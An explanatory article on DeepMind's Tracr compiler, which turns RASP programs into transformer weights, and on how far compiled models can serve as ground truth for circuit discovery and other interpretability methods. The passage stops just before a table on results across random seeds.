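# Tracr and the limits of compiled transformers as ground truth for interpretability

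## How Tracr turns a program into a transformer

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Google DeepMind released it in January 2023 as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how the components of a neural network produce its output. An ordinary transformer gets its weights from training, in which an optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are good. No one writes down the method that the finished network follows.

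Researchers can propose an explanation of how a trained model works, but they have no known correct answer to check it against. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) cite this problem as their reason for building Tracr. Tracr writes a transformer's weights directly from source code, without training, so its users know the compiled model's mechanism in advance and can compare it with an interpretability method's results.

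The difficulty has persisted since the paper was published. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the lack of accepted metrics for explanations as one of the main open problems. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is hard to tell whether a computation researchers have identified is sufficient to produce the behaviour or is only one of several mechanisms that jointly produce it.

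### Transformers and circuits

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words, and in Tracr's small programs they are usually single letters or numbers. At each token position, the transformer holds a vector that initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it, which lets earlier layers pass information to later ones.

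Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, which move information between positions. For a given position (the query), a head computes a score for every position it could read from (the keys). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head adds to the query position a weighted average of what it reads at the keys. If x is the residual stream, with one row per position, the whole operation is

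A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), output = A x W_OV.

The matrix W_QK determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies and which dimensions it writes to. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets negative numbers in the result to zero (ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Circuit discovery is the automatic search for a circuit, usually by removing connections and observing how the output changes. Researchers remove a connection by ablation, which replaces an internal activation so that it no longer carries its original information.

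When researchers don't know a model's true circuit, they commonly score a candidate by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the output still matches the intact model's, but these scores can mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, the score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. This happens partly because ablation also disturbs the surroundings in which the circuit operates. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 selected misrankings.

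### RASP, the source language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP as an abstract model of what a transformer can compute, much as finite automata model recurrent networks.

The basic object in RASP is the sequence operation (s-op), a function that takes the input sequence and returns another sequence of the same length. Two s-ops are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns h, e, l, l, o and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, so `3*indices` returns 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

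Only two instructions, `select` and `aggregate`, can move information between positions. `select` takes two s-ops, one for the keys and one for the queries, and a yes-or-no condition. It returns a selector, a square matrix with a 1 wherever the condition holds. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 0, 2 and the condition "key is less than query", the rows of the selector are 1 0 0, 0 0 0 and 1 1 0. For each row, `aggregate` averages the values in a sequence that the row selects. Applied to 10, 20, 30, it gives 10 for the first row, 0 for the second (where nothing is selected) and 15 for the third.

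| RASP | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|
| sequence operation | contents of the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | MLP layer |
| selector | attention pattern of a head |
| `select` and `aggregate` together | attention head |

The running example in the Tracr paper is a three-line program, `frac_prevs`, that computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
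prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is an elementwise operation that marks each "x" with a 1. The second selects, for every position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks at the selected positions. Weiss and colleagues had used the same computation as a subroutine for checking whether brackets balance. In a balanced sequence, the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones never falls below zero and ends at zero.

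RASP has the limits of the transformer architecture. Whether one position selects another depends only on those two positions, and a program cannot loop a number of times that depends on the input (a later language and compiler, *ALTA* (2025), adds loops). A RASP program therefore shows one way a transformer could do a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the size their programs called for, and the best passed 99.5% accuracy on seven of eight tasks. The program for sorting needed two layers, but a trained transformer with a single layer still reached 99.0% on average. Its attention was spread fairly evenly over the input, which suggested that it counted how often each symbol occurred and rebuilt the sorted sequence from the counts.

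In 2021, RASP's compiler only worked out how many layers and heads a program needed and how information flowed between them. Tracr derives the concrete weights, a step that Weiss and colleagues had left out of scope.

### The six compilation steps

Tracr first traces the program into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with `tokens` and `indices` as the sources and the program's output as the sink. For `frac_prevs`, `tokens` feeds into `is_x`, `indices` feeds into `prevs`, and `is_x` and `prevs` both feed into the output.

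In the second step, the compiler works out which values each node can take. The user must fix the vocabulary and maximum input length, so each list of values is finite. With the vocabulary {x, y} and at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1 and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The lists sometimes include values that never occur in practice, which takes up space but doesn't harm the result.

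Tracr needs these lists because of how it stores variables. By default, a variable is categorical, and the compiler gives it one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds a 1 and the others hold 0 (one-hot encoding). A numerical variable takes up a single dimension, which holds its value. Averaging requires the numerical form because the average of two different one-hot vectors is not the code for any value.

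The third step turns each node into part of a transformer, independently of the other nodes. Elementwise operations become MLPs. If the input and output are categorical, the MLP is a lookup table whose weights contain one entry for each possible input. For a function of two categorical variables, the first layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1) for each pair of values, where a and b are the one-hot entries for those values. The result is 1 only if both entries are 1, and the second layer then looks up the output for that pair. For numerical variables, the first layer sorts the input into buckets and the second assigns an output to each bucket. Nodes that select and aggregate become attention heads, which the next part describes.

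The fourth step assigns the pieces to layers. Finding the smallest possible model is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses a heuristic. It places each node according to the longest path from the input to that node, then merges layers whose contents can run in parallel. The layout is always correct but sometimes larger than necessary. Merging avoids extra layers in simple cases. For example, the bracket-checking subroutine calls `frac_prevs` twice, but its compiled model has no more layers than `frac_prevs` alone.

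In the fifth step, Tracr builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own set of dimensions, orthogonal to all the others. The variable keeps these dimensions through every layer, even if the program uses it only once. In the documentation published with the code, DeepMind compares these sets to chunks of the vector, where one node might write to the first five components and the next node to the following five. Every dimension has a label, such as `tokens:a`.

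Up to this point the compiler works in Craft, an intermediate language for linear algebra on labelled dimensions. Craft is analogous to assembly language, which sits between source code and machine code. The sixth step converts the Craft model into plain weight matrices. Tracr combines parallel heads into one attention layer and parallel MLPs into one MLP layer, splits W_QK and W_OV into the four matrices used in a standard implementation, and sets the network's depth and width to fit.

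Tracr produces a standard decoder-only transformer, the design that GPT models use, but without layer norm. Most transformers use layer norm to rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. A compiled model stores a numerical variable's value as a magnitude, so rescaling would change that value.

### How a head selects tokens

Tracr has to make a softmax approximate a RASP selector, which contains only zeros and ones. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, and its weights always sum to 1.

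It starts from a matrix that gives a score of 1 to every pair of query value and key value that meets the condition, and a score of 0 to every other pair. This alone fails when a row of the selector is empty. All scores in that row are then equal, and the softmax would spread its weight over every token as though the program had selected them all. For this reason each input to a compiled model must begin with a special beginning-of-sequence token, `bos`. Tracr adds a correction that gives `bos` a score of 1/2 for every query. That is more than an unselected token gets and less than a selected one gets, so `bos` takes the weight only if nothing else qualifies. Finally the compiler multiplies everything by an inverse temperature, 100 by default:

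W_QK = 100 × (selector matrix + `bos` correction).

At the "c" in the input "bos x a c x", `prevs` selects the first "x", the "a" and the "c" itself.

| Key | Score | Weight without the factor | Score × 100 | Weight with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bos | 0.5 | 0.153 | 50 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| x | 1 | 0.252 | 100 | 0.333 |
| a | 1 | 0.252 | 100 | 0.333 |
| c | 1 | 0.252 | 100 | 0.333 |
| x | 0 | 0.093 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

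The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. With raw scores of 1 and 0, a selected token has only e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of an unselected one, and almost a quarter of the total weight goes to unselected tokens. Multiplying the scores by 100 increases the ratio to e¹⁰⁰, and each of the three selected tokens then receives one third of the weight to within about twenty decimal places.

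W_OV then maps the value from the dimensions the head reads to those reserved for its output. Keys and queries must be categorical. The value may be categorical or numerical, but a categorical value works only if the head never selects more than one token at a time, because it would otherwise average their one-hot codes.

A variant of the `bos` correction lets a compiled model count. RASP's `selector_width` operation returns the number of ones in each row of a selector. To implement it, Tracr raises the score of `bos` to 1, so that the head always includes it, and has the head read only whether each token is `bos`. If the program selects w tokens, the head outputs 1/(1 + w), and an MLP recovers w. With three selected tokens, the head outputs 1/4, and the MLP computes 4 − 1 = 3. Lindner and colleagues use this to sort a list of distinct numbers. One head and one MLP count how many others are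 smaller than each number, and a second head moves the number to the position with that index.

### `frac_prevs` on "bos x a c x"

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: six encode the token (a, b, c, x, `bos` and a padding token), five encode the position (0 to 4), and one, labeled `one`, always contains 1 so that other components can use it as a constant. The other two are numerical and hold the program's variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

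The vector at the "a" starts with a 1 in `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one`, and zeros everywhere else. (The count of positions begins after `bos`.) The model has four layers: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The first layer does nothing. Tracr adds it because the architecture always begins with attention, but this program needs an MLP before it needs an attention head.

The first MLP computes `is_x` using a lookup table that returns 1 for the token "x" and 0 for all others, so it writes a 1 at both "x" positions. The second attention layer contains the single head the program needs. At each position, this head averages `is_x` over the tokens up to and including the current one and writes the result to `frac_prevs`.

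| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last MLP is empty as well, since every attention layer must be paired with an MLP, and the model's output is taken from the `frac_prevs` dimension, which holds 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Two of the four layers do nothing, and the dimensions for "b" and for padding, out of 14 in total, stay at zero throughout this run. Anyone who prints the residual stream after each layer can use the dimension labels to follow the program line by line.

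### Combinations of selectors

Tracr supports most of RASP but, apart from simple cases, does not compile selectors combined with "and", "or" or "not". For example, a RASP selector can require that the key's token equals the query's token and that the key's count equals the query's count. An attention head has no natural equivalent of such a combined condition when its two parts use different variables.

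Adding the score matrices of two selectors gives a score of 2 to tokens that both select, 1 to tokens that only one selects, and 0 to the rest. This works for "and" because a `bos` score of 3/2 falls between 1 and 2, and the factor of 100 leaves almost no weight on tokens below the highest score. It fails for "or" because tokens with a score of 1 should count equally with those at 2, but the same factor makes their weight e¹⁰⁰ times smaller. Lindner and colleagues proved that if the two selectors use separate variables, no single score matrix gives the right weights for "or", except when the conditions are of a very restricted kind.

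The programmer can work around this by merging the two key variables into one whose values are pairs, doing the same for the two query variables, and writing a single condition on the pairs. Any combination can be written this way, but the pairs take up more dimensions. Two variables with ten values each occupy 20 dimensions separately and 100 as a pair. The compiler could do this rewriting automatically, but Tracr's developers decided against it, partly because of the extra dimensions and partly because the pairs need extra MLPs, which would end the one-to-one match between selectors and attention heads.

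Sometimes a simpler workaround is enough. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program combines selectors to handle repeated numbers. The Tracr version instead adds a small multiple of the position to each number, so that no two are equal, and then sorts as before. With changes like this, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper.

### Uses that the authors proposed

One purpose of compiled models is to build researchers' intuition. They show in full detail how a transformer could carry out an algorithm, which helps researchers form hypotheses about models whose algorithm is unknown. Researchers can also use them to study a single phenomenon in a network they otherwise fully understand. The Tracr paper does this with superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which it induces by compressing compiled models.

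Another proposal is to test whether researchers understand a component of a trained model by replacing it with a compiled, hand-written version and checking whether the network still works. Neel Nanda and colleagues had done this by hand with a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The replacement could even improve performance, which is strong evidence for their explanation. A version of Tracr that compiled individual components could make such tests easier, and researchers might eventually build a library of programs that records what they know about trained networks.

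Tracr has drawn most attention as a way to test interpretability methods. One such method is a classifier probe, a small model trained to predict a feature from a network's internal activations. Researchers take a probe's success at a given layer as a sign that the layer represents the feature, although that inference is often unreliable. In a compiled model, they can check the probe's results against the dimensions known to hold the feature and the layer where it first appears. Lindner and colleagues hoped that collections of such cases would become benchmarks with numerical scores, though they regarded passing as a minimum requirement. Arthur Conmy and colleagues were early users, running their circuit-discovery method, ACDC, on compiled models in 2023. Researchers still compile RASP programs with Tracr for interpretability work, as in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across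 Neural Networks* (2026).

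## What counts as the correct circuit in a compiled model

To score a circuit-discovery method on a compiled model, researchers need a list of the connections the method should find. The RASP program does not contain this list, so they have to derive it from the model. In 2023 and 2024, two teams derived different lists from the same two compiled models.

Both teams treated a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Each component reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and each term in that sum is an edge. Ablating an edge changes what one component reads from one earlier component, while ablating a node changes what every later component reads from it.

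### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) that a circuit cannot run as a model on its own. Its components still need inputs from the edges outside it, and researchers have to decide what values those edges carry.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from a run on a different, "corrupted" input. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", Shi and colleagues suggest a corrupted version with 1901 in place of 1973. The sentence keeps its form but no longer implies that the war ended after 1973.

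Zero ablation removes everything an edge carries, while mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes this as an advantage of mean and resample ablation, because researchers can study a narrow task without removing, say, the general processing of grammar. Zero is also an arbitrary value that can push a network into states it never enters in normal use. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred resample ablation in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, because more interpretability projects had used it.

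### How ACDC searches for a circuit

ACDC works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It needs a set of inputs on which the model performs the task, a corrupted partner for each input, and a threshold τ.

1. Run the model on the corrupted inputs and store the activations.
2. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge of the full model G.
3. At the output node, take one incoming edge and overwrite it with its stored activation. This gives a smaller circuit, H_new. Edges that ACDC has already deleted stay overwritten.
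4. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. After testing every edge into that node, move one node closer to the input and repeat until no nodes are left.

D measures how far the circuit's output is from the full model's. For language models it is usually the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Compiled models don't output probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the ordinary (L2) distance between the two outputs. A higher τ generally gives a smaller circuit. The zero-ablation version of the algorithm differs only in overwriting edges with zeros.

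Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two pruning methods that they adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the model's components, with an objective that rewards faithful output and few components. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output and keeps the k highest-scoring components. Both methods select nodes, so Conmy and colleagues converted the results to edges by including every edge between two selected nodes.

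They then scored each method on how well it separated the edges in the ground-truth circuit from the others. The true-positive rate is the share of correct edges that a method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect edges that it keeps. Each value of τ, or of the equivalent setting in SP and HISP, gives one pair of rates, and these pairs form the ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if some setting keeps all the correct edges and no others.

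Random guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, but Conmy and colleagues joined the points in steps that assume the worst result between one point and the next, which can push the score well below 0.5. For example, a method that can return only the whole model or a small circuit with a fifth of the correct edges and no incorrect ones gets an AUC of 0.2.

### The 2023 test on two compiled models

The test used two models compiled with Tracr. The first, tracr-xproportion, is the `frac_prevs` program under another name, and its ground-truth circuit has 10 edges. The second, tracr-reverse, reverses a list, and its circuit has 15. For the corrupted inputs, Conmy and colleagues shuffled the original inputs so that none had itself as a partner. The methods got these AUCs for edges:

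| Method | Ablation | tracr-xproportion | tracr-reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | resample | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| SP | resample | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| HISP | resample | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| ACDC | zero | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP | zero | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP | zero | 0.679 | 0.577 |

With resample ablation, no method came close to recovering either circuit. Conmy and colleagues write in their main text that ACDC had the highest AUC on tracr-reverse, but in their appendix HISP scored 0.577 and ACDC 0.200. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, and according to the paper any threshold above zero was enough. SP improved too, while HISP's scores stayed the same.

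Readers could easily blame the algorithm for the low scores. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of notes on the paper, lists tracr-reverse among the tasks on which ACDC did badly and calls its result on tracr-xproportion underwhelming.

### An edge that carries only positions

Miller and colleagues traced the low scores to the ground-truth circuits. Conmy and colleagues had listed the edges each model needs under zero ablation, but then searched for them with resample ablation.

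Only four nodes matter in tracr-xproportion: the input, the first MLP, the head in the second attention layer and the output. Four edges connect them, if a head's queries, keys and values count as one destination (the figure of 10 comes from a finer division). The effect of ablating each edge is easy to work out by hand. On the input "bos x a c x", the intact model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. With "bos c x x a" as the corrupted input, the results are:

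| Ablated edge | What the model uses from it | Output, resample ablation | Output, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| input → MLP | tokens | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP → head | `is_x` | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| input → head | positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 |
| head → output | `frac_prevs` | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Resampling any edge except the one from the input to the head makes the model output the correct answer for the replacement input instead of the original. ACDC measures a large change in the output and keeps the edge.

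The edge from the input to the head carries both tokens and positions, but the head uses only the positions, to decide which tokens came earlier. Each position has the same code in "bos c x x a" as in "bos x a c x". Resampling the edge therefore doesn't change where the head attends or what the model outputs, so ACDC deletes the edge at any threshold above zero. Mean ablation would also leave the output unchanged if it used a separate average for each position.

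Zero ablation erases the positions, so all the attention scores become 0 and the softmax weights the five tokens equally. Two of those tokens are "x", so the model outputs 2/5 everywhere, and the edge has to stay in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues made a new list of the edges each model needs under resample ablation. They also changed SP and HISP to work on edges directly, because two nodes can both be important when the edge between them is not. In the 2023 results, for example, SP with zero ablation separated the correct nodes from the others perfectly in both models (AUC 1.000), but scored only 0.829 and 0.801 on edges. With the new lists and the edge-based versions, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly.

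### Most of tracr-reverse disappears

The two lists differ far more for tracr-reverse. Its program counts the tokens, finds the position opposite each one, and uses a final attention head to copy the token from there. AutoCircuit's *Reverse official*, a documentation page for the code library that Miller and colleagues released, lists 10 edges for the zero-ablation circuit and 2 for the resample-ablation circuit.

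The two remaining edges carry the tokens from the input to the final head and then to the output. The other eight find the opposite position. All the test inputs had the same length, so each position had the same opposite in every input. Resample ablation doesn't remove information that stays constant across inputs, so the circuit it defines as correct shows that a head moves tokens but omits the steps that make the result a reversed list.

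If the test inputs had different lengths, the token count would vary, and resample ablation could destroy it. Most of the eight edges would then belong in the circuit, even though the weights and the type of ablation were the same. The ground truth therefore also depends on the test inputs.

Even the zero-ablation circuit leaves out part of what the compiled weights do, because neither list includes the edges that supply the first head's queries and keys. This head gives every token the same attention score in order to count the tokens. Zeroing the scores keeps them equal, so the head's output stays the same.

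### The randomised positions

Conmy and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. In an appendix, they report randomising the positional embeddings (the part of the input that encodes each token's place) in the corrupted inputs for the compiled models. Without this change, they write, ACDC did not recover the components that depend only on position. Randomising makes the positions vary, so resample ablation can destroy the positional information and ACDC has to keep the edge from the input to the head.

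The published scores are hard to reconcile with randomised positions. If the scored runs had used them, ACDC should have found the position edges in tracr-reverse and scored well above 0.200. The randomisation may have applied only to the appendix's separate experiments on individual neurons, in which ACDC did recover the right graphs.

The score of 0.200 fits this reading. Under pessimistic scoring, a method scores 0.200 if it finds a fifth of the correct edges and no incorrect ones, and AutoCircuit's resample-ablation circuit contains 2 of the 10 edges in the zero-ablation circuit. The match may be a coincidence, because Conmy and colleagues counted the edges differently.

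### Whether the dispute is only about labels

A labelling mistake largely explains ACDC's low scores in 2023, so they are not evidence that it searches badly. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against the wrong list, and the scores rose to 1 when Miller and colleagues supplied the right one.

However, the program doesn't determine which list is right. Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't define the best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. For tracr-xproportion, researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. If it is, the zero-ablation circuit is the ground truth, but if the positions are given, the resample-ablation circuit is.

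Tracr's users know which head implements `prevs`, which dimensions that head reads and what it writes, and none of this depends on an ablation. But a list of the edges that the model needs also depends on how the other edges are ablated, so different ablations can give different lists that each describe the same weights correctly.

In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a reader raised a version of the objection, arguing that a clearly stated question has one correct kind of ablation. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch needs zero ablation. A reply on the paper's behalf agreed and said that this was the point of the claim that the ablation determines the task. The two positions are therefore compatible, because a circuit is undefined only when the question doesn't specify the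 ablation.

An ablation that everyone had reason to use by default would be a stronger challenge. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing an activation with the constant that harms the model's performance least, and argues that this is in a certain sense the canonical way to measure a component's importance. But whether the position edge belongs in the circuit still depends on whether the constant can differ between positions. If it can, it can encode the positions and the edge is unnecessary; otherwise, the edge stays.

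Researchers can avoid the mismatch by using the same ablation that produced the list. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which introduced a method that learns a mask over edges, did this and recovered both zero-ablation circuits perfectly. Its experiments on GPT-2 used resample ablation, so the perfect scores come from a different setting than the language-model results.

The same issue affects tests that don't measure recovery. Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it destroys the model's ability to do the task, and whether it is free of unnecessary edges. Both Tracr circuits they examined passed all three tests. But the edge from the input to the head in tracr-xproportion would count as unnecessary under resample ablation that leaves positions unchanged.

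The choice of ablation also affects results on trained models, where no source program exists. Miller and colleagues re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers who found it had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They had specified the circuit as a set of edges but ablated the nodes outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, reports several complementary checks instead of a single score because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

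## How compiled models differ from trained ones

ACDC's perfect scores on two compiled circuits are useful evidence about trained networks only if compiled and trained models are alike in the ways that affect how well ACDC works. A compiled model can be unrealistic in its weights, in how it represents information, or in the algorithm it carries out. These are separate problems, since a network with ordinary-looking weights could still run an algorithm that training would never produce.

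### Weights and layout

Tracr builds its layers from hand-coded matrices, which Lindner and colleagues call unrealistic and inefficient. These matrices are mostly zeros, as the attention head in `frac_prevs` shows. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, so W_QK has 196 entries, of which 180 are zero. Fifteen entries equal 100, one for each pair of positions where the key comes no later than the query, and the `bos` correction equals 50. W_OV has a single non-zero entry, which copies `is_x` into `frac_prevs`. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) point out in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* that trained weights, by contrast, are dense and unstructured. Lindner and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, training each layer separately and then assembling the layers by hand.

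One way Tracr's compiled models are unrealistic is that each feature lies along its own axis of the residual stream, so it can be read off a single dimension. Researchers can easily change this by rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The model then computes exactly the same outputs, but each feature is spread over many dimensions.

Even after rotation, each variable in a compiled model still has its own subspace in every layer. Trained models use a more compressed representation and probably reuse the same dimensions for several features.

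### Superposition

In superposition, a network represents extra features by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into 0. When the first two are active together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features are read at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are rarely active at the same time.

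Anthropic researchers studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks on data with known features. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), this line of work led to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features in transformers. When Lindner and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had studied superposition in detail only in networks of one or two layers that ran very simple algorithms. Compiled models offered a way to study it in multi-step programs, but ordinary compiled models have no superposition, so Lindner and colleagues had to induce it.

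### Compressing a compiled model

They did this with one learned matrix, W, which compresses the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. Whenever a layer reads from the stream, the model multiplies by Wᵀ to expand the vector back to D dimensions. Whenever a layer writes, the model multiplies by W to compress the result. Every layer shares the same W, and all the other weights stay frozen as Tracr wrote them. Gradient descent adjusts W to minimise the average over inputs of L_out + L_layer, where

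L_out = loss(f(x), f̂(x)), L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))².

Here f(x) is the compiled model's output, hᵢ(x) is the output of its layer i, and hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The output loss is the mean squared error for numerical outputs and the cross-entropy for categorical ones. It trains the compressed model to produce the right answer, and the layer loss trains it to do so through the same intermediate steps as the compiled model.

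William Baker rebuilt the compression procedure for a 2023 master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr*. With the layer loss alone, compressed versions of random programs matched the originals' output only about 70% of the time on average, and many failed completely. Adding the output loss raised the average to 98%.

Lindner and colleagues could shrink the residual stream of `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, the three features that the program depends on, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had dimensions to themselves. The compression matrix W discarded the codes for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't use. It stored the position codes in overlapping directions, as the theory of superposition predicts for features that are never active together.

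The directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x` partly overlapped, apparently because the two variables carry nearly the same information. This result went beyond those from the earlier toy models.

### How compression loses the ground truth

The second test used `sort_unique`, the program that sorts distinct numbers by counting how many others are smaller. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. (A value of 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction.)

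Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to `target_pos`, the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model gives every possible place its own dimension. The compressed model seemed to encode the place as a magnitude along a single dimension.

The compressed model seems to keep the program's two steps, since it still computes a position and then moves the number there. But the compiler's label `target_pos:3` describes a feature that is 1 when the target is position 3 and 0 otherwise, and the compressed model may no longer contain that feature. If a researcher used the labels to score methods for finding features, a method that correctly found one numerical variable would score lower than one that reported six separate features. To correct the labels, the researcher would first have to interpret the compressed model, which compiled models were meant to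 make unnecessary.

This happened even though training could change only W. Lindner and colleagues considered giving each layer its own projection or training other weights as well. Either change could make the models more realistic, but would also make it easier for training to move them away from the program. They also saw the discrepancy as an opportunity to learn how networks tend to represent a computation.

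### Whether trained transformers run RASP-like programs

Even if a compiled model had perfectly realistic weights, its algorithm might still differ from those that trained models learn. RASP describes tasks that map an input sequence to a discrete output sequence, while a language model maps its input to a probability distribution over the next token. Circuits in language models often contain components that make some tokens more likely and others less likely, which RASP cannot express. RASP's selectors also either select a position or ignore it, while trained attention can give positions different weights.

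Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested whether trained transformers implement RASP programs. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models, with one to four layers, on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets). Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs up to 150.

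Their method first rewrites the trained model as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Every path through the network becomes a separate variable. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer norm, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A four-layer model that finds the most frequent token in a string produced a program with 16,201,616 lines.

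The second step removes every line that the output doesn't depend on, using learned masks similar to those in circuit discovery. Where possible, it also replaces learned matrices with simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query". Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the model's answer on at least 90% of inputs.

| Tasks | Total | Models that handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
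|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The figures are for the best model on each task. None of the six that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled.

Many of the extracted programs are very short. The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which average all the tokens and output the most frequent one. A model that copies strings without repeated tokens uses two attention steps. The first records which token precedes each position, and the second finds the earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The first step of the extraction method can turn any transformer with replaceable layer norms into some D-RASP program, so the evidence is how short the programs are.

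Trained models do not necessarily learn programs that Tracr could compile. To sort a list, the trained model writes out one number at a time, and its attention favours the smallest number larger than the last one written. No single RASP selector can do this, because a selector compares only two positions and finding the smallest number depends on all of them. Graded attention can do it by giving higher scores to numbers closer in value to the last one written. Tracr's `sort_unique` program instead moves every number into place at once. The task format explains part of this difference, but the example shows that a trained model can learn a simple program unlike the one a person would write for Tracr.

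### Where extraction failed

For five of the formal languages, the models handled longer inputs but the method could not decompile them, because replacing their layer norms with linear operations changed their behaviour too much. One was the language of brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12. Tracr leaves out layer norm, so a compiled model cannot show how a network might use it in a computation.

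Models that fail on long inputs might still have a simple program that works for short ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and required the extracted program to match them only on short inputs. Only three became decompilable. Good performance on a set of inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a short program for those inputs.

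They also trained ten copies of one model for each of eight tasks, changing only the random seed. Five of the tasks show how much the results varied:

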